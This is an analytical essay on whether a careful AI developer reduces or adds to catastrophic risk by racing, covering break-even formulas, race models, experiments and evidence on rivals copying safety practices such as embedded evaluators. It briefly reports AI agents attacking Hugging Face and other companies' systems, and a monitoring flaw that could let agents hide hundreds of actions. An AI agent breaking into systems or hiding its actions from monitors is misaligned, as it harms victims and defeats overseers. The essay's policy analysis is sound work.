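Taking part therefore lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, before counting the harm from racing. If one more competitor makes everyone hurry, and this raises everyone's risk by more than 2.5 points, the careful developer should have stayed out.

Now suppose that its example also leads rivals to adopt safeguards that cut their risk from 20 to 16 per cent. The total before racing falls to 14.5 per cent, and the limit rises to 5.5 points. In general, taking part pays if

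$$a < q(r - c) + (1 - q)s$$

where *a* is the risk added by racing, *q* is the careful developer's chance of being first, *r* and *c* are the risks from a rival's AI and from its own, and *s* is the reduction in rivals' risk that its example brings about. In this case 3 of the 5.5 points come from influence on rivals, who are three times as likely to get there first. A developer that is unlikely to win has to do most of its good through other companies.

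The limit is very sensitive to assumptions that the basic version leaves out.

| What is assumed | Total risk before racing | Most that racing may add |
|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| Rivals' risk falls by 4 points | 14.5% | 5.5 points |
| The careful developer's risk is really 15% | 18.75% | 1.25 points |
| Its staff would otherwise have cut rivals' risk to 18% | 17.5% | 0.5 points |
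| Half of rivals' danger remains after it builds AI first | 19.75% | 0.25 points |
| Its risk is the same as its rivals' | 20% | none |

The second-last row addresses the objection that rivals could still cause a catastrophe after the careful developer succeeds, which the basic case ignores. If they later build their own systems with half the original danger, the total risk is the careful developer's 10 per cent plus half of 20 per cent on the remaining 90 per cent, or 19 per cent. On these numbers, getting there first lowers the total risk only if it removes at least 44 per cent of the danger from everyone else. A careful developer might manage this by using its AI to defend against dangerous systems, as Amodei hopes, or by giving governments time to act.

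The calculation also assumes that the first premise is true. Suppose that a respectable company's presence makes an effective worldwide halt less likely, and that a halt would remove the whole 20 per cent risk. A fall of 12.5 percentage points in the chance of a halt would then cancel the basic case's gain.

Comparing the limit with the historical argument requires knowing how much each extra year of preparation would lower the risk. If a year would lower it by one percentage point, a developer that brings powerful AI forward by two and a half years reaches its 2.5-point limit. Alexander's estimate of one to five years includes values below and above that threshold. If a year would lower the risk by only a quarter of a point, the developer could bring AI forward by ten years before doing net harm.

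Founders have to estimate most of these numbers themselves, and they have an interest in the answer. A founder who puts the company's own risk at 10 per cent when it is 15 doubles the limit without noticing. Carlsmith says that owning shares in an AI company could make him less willing to push for steps that hurt it, and he plans to arrange his finances so he can afford to leave. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost. Mowshowitz sees the same weakness in Amodei's promise to stop, because Amodei doesn't explain why he would notice that safe AI was impossible or act on it. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed a successful, careful AI company as one of four ways to reduce the risk. But he warned that until AI becomes truly dangerous, the company's leaders will nearly always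 have an argument for moving fast and raising money now so they can do good later.

The error also does more harm when several companies make it. Suppose four founders each believe that their own company's risk would be 10 per cent and everyone else's is 20, and that each new company would add one point through racing. One point is less than 2.5, so all four go ahead. If none of their companies is safer than the rest, together they raise the total from 20 to 24 per cent, even though each founder calculated that going ahead would lower it.

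The two sides disagree most about how much care can reduce the danger of AI built with present methods, and this assumption affects nearly every term in the formula. Someone who thinks care halves the risk has a reason to want a careful company to win and rivals to copy it. Yudkowsky and Soares think care achieves almost nothing, so to them a careful developer is about as dangerous as the others, and rivals would gain nothing by copying its safeguards. In their view, the only useful thing left is time to arrange a halt, and another competitor reduces that time.

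It doesn't account for every disagreement. Carlsmith and Mowshowitz both consider current safety work badly inadequate. But Carlsmith feels worse about a world without Anthropic, while Mowshowitz thinks the company's influence on safety is too small a benefit to justify joining the race to superintelligence. They differ mainly over how much one more strong competitor speeds up the race and how much good its influence does, and the invented numbers can't settle either question.

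### Whether anyone may impose the risk

Some opponents would reject the argument even if the calculation supported it. They hold that nobody may take a serious chance of killing everyone on Earth, even if others are willing to do so. In the basic case, the careful developer has a 2.5 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. Supporters will point out that this replaces a 5 per cent chance that a rival would have caused it, but these opponents object that a private company is still taking that risk without having asked anybody.

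One critic compares this to murder. If several people are planning to kill Bob, having a method that is slightly less likely to work doesn't justify joining them. A defender replied that a person you decline to murder stays alive, whereas another developer might kill humanity whatever you do. But Bob might also die whatever you do, because other people are trying to kill him, so this reply doesn't refute the comparison.

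The defender's other reply, that most people accept exceptions to strict rules when others are already breaking them, is better. Allied soldiers were right to kill in the Second World War, and someone who hates nuclear weapons may still oppose their country giving them up alone. The critic answered that people keep such rules because they calculate badly when the stakes are high, and that a general who calls war inevitable will never accept the blame for starting one. Both are arguing about which rule would have the best results if people followed it, so the likely consequences still matter.

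Carlsmith accepts much of the objection. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk, and that medical and economic benefits do not justify building superintelligence with today's understanding. He thinks even a purely selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else might build it anyway. He still doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally.

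A natural reply is that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. Each should therefore do what it would want all of them to do, which is stop. Carlsmith answers that this reasoning works only among people whose decisions resemble one another's, and that some developers say they would continue whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's restraint would not influence them.

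Some evidence suggests that fewer developers now fit that description. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field because they did not think they could safely slow down alone. People who all say this should find it easier to stop together than Carlsmith assumed a year earlier, though they lose nothing by saying it.

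Critics also think that one company's departure would achieve more than Carlsmith allows. No business of that size has shut down its most profitable work for fear of causing human extinction, and doing so might shock the public and employees at other companies into believing that the danger was real. Carlsmith himself thinks Anthropic may at some point need to drop out alone and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it shares freely, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

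## Testing the estimate with models of technology races

To use the break-even calculation, founders must guess how much risk another competitor adds by making everyone hurry. Economists and political scientists have tried to derive this added risk from the competitors' incentives. They build mathematical games in which each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

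### How a close rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

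A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the follower by *D*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and it can then expect almost *s* − *D*. Overtaking pays if

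$$s - D > s(1 - e), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s > \frac{D}{e}$$

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.3 and would expect a better payoff than the 0.25 it expects from losing.

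If an entrant joins 0.1 behind the leader and its enmity is also 0.5, the leader's safety can be no higher than 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 per cent. If the entrant's enmity is only 0.2, it will not try to overtake unless the leader's safety exceeds 0.5. The original follower still holds the leader to 0.4, and the risk stays at 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so this example extends their model. In general, an entrant does not raise the risk if its *D*/*e* is at least as large as the smallest among the existing followers, which here requires an enmity of 0.25 or less. A binding promise to keep its safety at 0.3 or above would work equally well, because the entrant could not then go low enough to overtake.

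Enmity here means caring who wins even if the winner succeeds safely. Altman's 2015 wish for someone other than Google to build AI first is an example, as is Amodei's fear of authoritarian states having it. Distrust of a rival's safety work doesn't count as enmity, because *s* already includes the rival's chance of disaster. A developer can have high enmity and still sincerely fear disaster, as the founders of several AI companies seem to have done.

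Low enmity also stops helping if the entrant takes a narrow lead. Suppose it starts 0.1 ahead of the old leader, whose enmity is 0.5. Competition from the old leader, now the closest follower, reduces the entrant's safety to 0.2, so the risk is again 80 per cent, even though the team that cares least about winning is in front. The entrant has to lead by more than 0.2 to make the race safer than before. In this model, a careful developer should either stay well back or get well ahead, but Anthropic and OpenAI are currently close together.

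### The number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when nature draws each team's capability at random between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is 1, the largest possible gap in capability equals what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
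|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is *μ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so it halves between two teams and five. Extra teams can instead lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At *μ* = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

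Ignorance is safest throughout, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Whether public or private knowledge is safer depends on enmity. Public knowledge is safer in the table at an enmity of 0.5, but at an enmity of 1, with two teams and *μ* = 2, the risk is 42 per cent with public knowledge and 33 per cent with private knowledge.

This result also depends on the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so a lead improves a team's chances but doesn't guarantee victory. As luck shrinks to nothing, their leader's safety approaches the same *D*/*e*. With more luck, cutting corners gives a team less of an advantage, and public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge even at an enmity of 0.9. They suggest that luck matters less as researchers become surer how investment turns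 into progress. Scaling laws have made one part of AI development unusually predictable, which would put AI races towards the dangerous, low-luck end of the model's range.

### Whether safety research and subsidies help

In 2022, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled how competition might cancel the benefit of a new safety method, even one that every company can use. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model, compares the effect to drivers taking more risks because they wear seat belts. The method makes an AI of a given performance safer, but companies may use it to build a more powerful AI that is just as dangerous as before. The method is certain to lower the risk if companies have already pushed performance as far as is practical, because they cannot then trade the added safety for more performance. Small safety discoveries may therefore help most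 when companies care least about safety.

Funders face a similar problem. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, higher performance can make safety harder to achieve. The researchers call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is expensive, and they solve the game numerically to find the effect of subsidising such a developer's computing.

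A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually works better than subsidising the rivals, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes disaster more likely. A philanthropist considering a stake in a safety-focused AI company would therefore need to know that it was far more careful than its rivals. By 2026, no philanthropist could offer a subsidy large enough to stop OpenAI and Google from competing.

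### Whether one developer's restraint slows the others

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe destroys every company's stake, but each one counts only its own share of the danger and also hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers total hazard by at least

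$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake, and *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. Gan's figures for three companies give 8.3 per cent a month. A common rule that binds all of them takes away the advantage of arriving first and makes them count the whole danger, so they would accept a month that saved only 0.25 per cent.

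| Companies | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three racing companies are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set *κ* so that three companies would choose to spend half their computing on research. The differences between rows are more informative. Adding a third company raises the risk by 22 percentage points, while the basic break-even case allows an increase of only 2.5, though from a much lower starting risk. Adding a fourth raises it by 6, partly because companies then reach the model's ceiling on research spending.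 If the pattern is right, joining a race between two companies does much more harm than joining one that is already crowded, so the case against founding Anthropic in 2021 may be stronger than the case against running it now. However, the model treats all companies as identical, so it cannot show what a more careful one would contribute.

In the model, if every company copied a careful one and raised the share of its computing used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, even though the companies would also race faster. That is a large reduction, but a common limit on speed would reduce the risk much more.

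One company's restraint achieves less. Gan finds that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each company keeps whether it wins or loses, where *N* is the number of companies. If the prize is less than that, they speed up. With three companies the threshold is three, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so rivals do not react to a small slowdown, but they partly match a larger one. With four companies the threshold rises to eight.

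Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and if one company credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Adding companies still makes the race more dangerous. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

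The same researchers find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve the outcome by making private companies more careful. This is the closest any of these models comes to supporting entry by a careful developer, but a government project, unlike a private developer, would not have to earn its next training budget from customers.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment. Society's ability to keep AI safe improves at a steady rate *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of that safety level, there is a danger of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Staying at the safety level together is an equilibrium if the effective danger is at least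 (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth each company gets when both race. Racing is an equilibrium if the danger is no more than (1 − *g*)*α*.

In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the thresholds for danger are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Above 1, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is. Between the two thresholds, either can be an equilibrium, and both companies would prefer pacing. But a company can't bring about pacing alone if its rival is determined to race. At a danger of 0.9, a leader that slows down against such a rival earns slightly less than one that keeps racing.

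Greater danger makes restraint easier in this model because the companies have more to lose. A developer that convinced its rivals that the danger was real could therefore help even if it had no better safety methods. Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can build models internally for a long time before its rival sees them can gain a larger lead by cheating, and pacing may collapse. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals could be dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't react to what they learn. AI companies can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether they should disclose what their unreleased models can do.

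### Experiments on race behaviour

Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whatever works for others rather than calculate an equilibrium. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams need several rounds to finish. Safe teams bear the cost of precautions and advance one step a round. Unsafe teams advance *v* steps but may suffer a disaster with probability *p*. When the final prize is much larger than anything teams earn on the way, they do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe, provided *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*v*. But *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) shows that imitation favours safety only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*v*). This threshold is higher because an unsafe team takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe team gets half at best.

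If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, unsafe behaviour spreads even though all the teams would be better off if they all acted safely. Below 33 per cent, the teams do better by taking the risk, and *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) warns that punishing every unsafe team can then stifle useful innovation. That warning has little relevance to catastrophic AI risk, because a disaster in the original model hurts only the team that caused it.

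Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game online. Each pair of participants ran competing companies and chose Safe or Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each time. The company further ahead won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner could still lose everything. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent if it had chosen Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if it had chosen Unsafe in only some.

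Both of the researchers' main registered predictions failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

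The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

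The experiment gives some evidence that both recklessness and care spread between rivals. The researchers caution that these are associations, since each move depends on everything before it. Every participant had a competitor, so nobody can tell from the data how much less risk people would take without one. Reckless players also endangered only their own winnings.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same game, including versions with more than two companies, and found more extreme strategies among them than among people. Neither experiment tested executives with real money and careers at stake, and nobody has measured enmity or the value of a head start at an actual AI company.

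### Capital, customers, regulation and repeated rounds

These models mostly ignore the cost of entering the race. In Armstrong's model, teams get their capability for free. In Fudenberg and Koh's, companies pay nothing directly for development. Jensen and colleagues include the cost of computing, but no one can enter or leave their race. In reality, the cost keeps most would-be entrants out, which, judging by these models, is good for safety. But developers already in the race have fixed payments to make, so slowing down costs them more than it does in the models.

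The companies in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers. Under the common rule they would give customers about 95 per cent of their computing, which a real company might find quite profitable while demand for its existing models lasted. Customers can also reward safety directly. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but often crashed.

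A legal minimum for safety could greatly reduce the risk in Armstrong's model. Suppose the law required every team to keep its safety at 0.5 or above. In the two-team example, the follower can win only by setting its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's, so it could overtake only if the leader's safety exceeded 0.7. The leader could therefore, without being overtaken, choose 0.7, which is above the legal minimum, and the risk would fall from 60 to 30 per cent.

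Armstrong's race also happens only once. Fudenberg and Koh's model and the evolutionary models include repeated decisions, so a developer can respond to others' restraint with its own. But in Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, the first disaster ends the game. AI companies have already had smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which may change how dangerous the companies think the race is while they can still slow down.

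## Checking whether rivals copy safer practices

In the break-even example where a careful developer's conduct made its rivals safer, that influence accounted for more than half the benefit of taking part. The race models mostly leave this influence out. A founder or funder who counts on it needs evidence that other companies adopt a safer practice after one company does, and that they would not have adopted it anyway.

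### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei expects three things to raise standards elsewhere: published safety techniques that rivals can use, responsible practices that rivals must match to compete for recruits and customers, and detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. He stresses that he is not arguing for a rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

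Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a practice they thought was responsible. He asks each of those recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

The account is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, some of whom care about safety. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" first, as Fortune (2025) reported. But Amodei names no practice, rival or date, so outsiders can't check his claim. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would lead rivals to overestimate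 how much recruits care about it. Hiring is also a weaker signal if people join for the pay, and Eastern Eye reports that Amodei suspects this of some new employees.

Amodei says a leading company can "pull others upward with more force" but also accelerates the field. In the break-even formula, a bigger lead therefore increases both *s*, the reduction in rivals' risk, and *a*, the risk added by racing, so a company that takes credit for the reduction must also accept some blame for the added risk.

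Four questions help test a claim that rivals copied a safer practice: who moved first, how soon the others followed, whether they copied what the practice obliges a company to do or only its name, and whether an incident or a law would explain the change just as well. The last question matters most for judging the counterfactual effect. If a scandal would have pushed every company into the same reform anyway, the careful developer made no difference by adopting it first.

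### Frontier safety policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls it the first of its kind and says other leading companies followed with their own versions. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises to withhold a model that is too risky until it has adequate safeguards.

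OpenAI published its version in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Meta published its own in February 2025, and xAI released a draft the same month. By the end of that year, the policies had enough in common for METR to publish a review of their shared elements. Anthropic therefore does well on the first two questions.

Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that government pressure is a serious rival explanation. No American law required these policies in 2023, so legal duties can't explain OpenAI's quick response, but the British government was asking leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Meta and xAI promised to publish frameworks by early 2025, which explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does. Supporters can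 reply that governments found it easier to ask for such policies once one company had written one. That seems likely, and if so, Anthropic deserves some credit for the government pressure.

Legal requirements have since become a stronger influence on developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

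Rivals copied the testing more closely than the promise to stop. According to the index, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision whether to release the model. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no framework. Companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

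### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer and can examine its internal systems. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give such evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. They would check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). The same day, Altman called the commitment a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same".

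Other leaders were less definite. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not explicitly commit xAI, as LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) noted. Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Altman's reply came within hours and used nearly the same words, so Anthropic's pledge almost certainly affected what he promised and when. But OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, so Anthropic did not invent the practice. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

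OpenAI had tried embedding evaluators before Anthropic made its pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Anthropic's September pledge was new in promising evaluators permanent access as good as an employee's.

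Both promises also followed an obvious incident. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a few days before the pledge had drawn responses from lawmakers in both parties, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing for weeks how to pace AI. The attack and the public alarm probably explain why both companies were ready to accept more scrutiny, but Anthropic's pledge better explains why Altman promised this particular kind.

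### What the evaluators can see and publish

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more open (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, about five weeks after the pledge. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI safety or the inner workings of models. Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four.

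| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, under a promise of permanent access | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Material needed to test four agreed claims about selected models |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
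| Employees | May share information as with a colleague working on alignment risk | Substantive talks only with approved staff, unless OpenAI is involved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, preset categories | Apollo draws its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence |
| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether redactions were justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

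Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes these terms and notes that OpenAI agreed not to demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The other three agreements are narrow as well. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had proposed a much broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was one of the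 main purposes of Anthropic's pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a more practical complaint to NPR. None of OpenAI's evaluators can read Slack, its employees' messaging system, and she said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that the field had no standards for such work yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company added that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list.

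OpenAI has so far copied only part of what Altman promised. Three safety researchers it recently fired call the agreements a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment.

Anthropic's most generous terms also apply to only one organisation. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish, so Apollo has more freedom at OpenAI than SecureBio has at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. But Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, which banks can't do with their regulators.

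### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between the pledges and the first agreements, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It describes four layers of control: a company should monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and make an independent board committee responsible for overseeing them.

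The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It sets up no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

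The Accord makes it harder to credit Anthropic for OpenAI's November agreements. OpenAI wrote that the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds it telling that OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. The Accord calls only for an outside auditor, and OpenAI's arrangement is closer to that than to employee-like access.

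Anthropic may have influenced the Accord. Amodei says the Accord advocated steps similar to his own across the industry. It also extended outside checks to xAI, which had made no clear promise. But the Accord followed reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, so the government had its own reasons to act. The evidence suggests that Anthropic's pledge probably led OpenAI to make a stronger promise than it otherwise would have, but OpenAI has not yet kept that promise.

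### Scoring companies over time

If safer practices were spreading through the industry, companies' safety ratings should rise and the lower-rated companies should start to catch up. The Future of Life Institute publishes such ratings about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards and deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. One was Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the race models. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas.

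| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
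| Mistral | not rated | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, while four fell and three stayed the same. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the top performers were already pulling further ahead in the winter edition. These results don't suggest that the industry is following its most careful company towards safer practices.

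The grades are a rough measure, though. OpenAI's 2.28 is only just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its fall may mean little. The two editions are also not strictly comparable, because in the summer the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and the panel gained a member. The index depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, AFP reports that Mistral, whose models anyone can download and modify, said the framework did not suit its approach. The institute also campaigns as well as grading companies, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

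The evidence also stops three months before Amodei's pledge, so the grades do not cover embedded evaluators or the Accord. The next edition will be a better test of whether those raised standards outside Anthropic, but higher grades would not show who caused the improvement. OpenAI now leads in risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with outside testers, so Anthropic may have something to copy from it in that area.

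### Whether rivals also copied the pace

The same four questions apply to product releases. In February 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software on a programmer's own computer. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. Both companies followed Anthropic faster than they had with safety policies, and both copied the substance. No law or accident forced them to. But other companies were already working on coding agents, so OpenAI and Google might have built theirs at about the same time without Anthropic.

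One product can't establish a pattern, and nobody seems to have systematically measured how much Anthropic's releases have hurried its rivals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index panel, says that the capabilities race "has become more extreme" despite good safety work in the industry, but he does not say which company is responsible. Release dates have also become harder to interpret because governments now affect them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of launch, and OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions, according to the Future of Life Institute.

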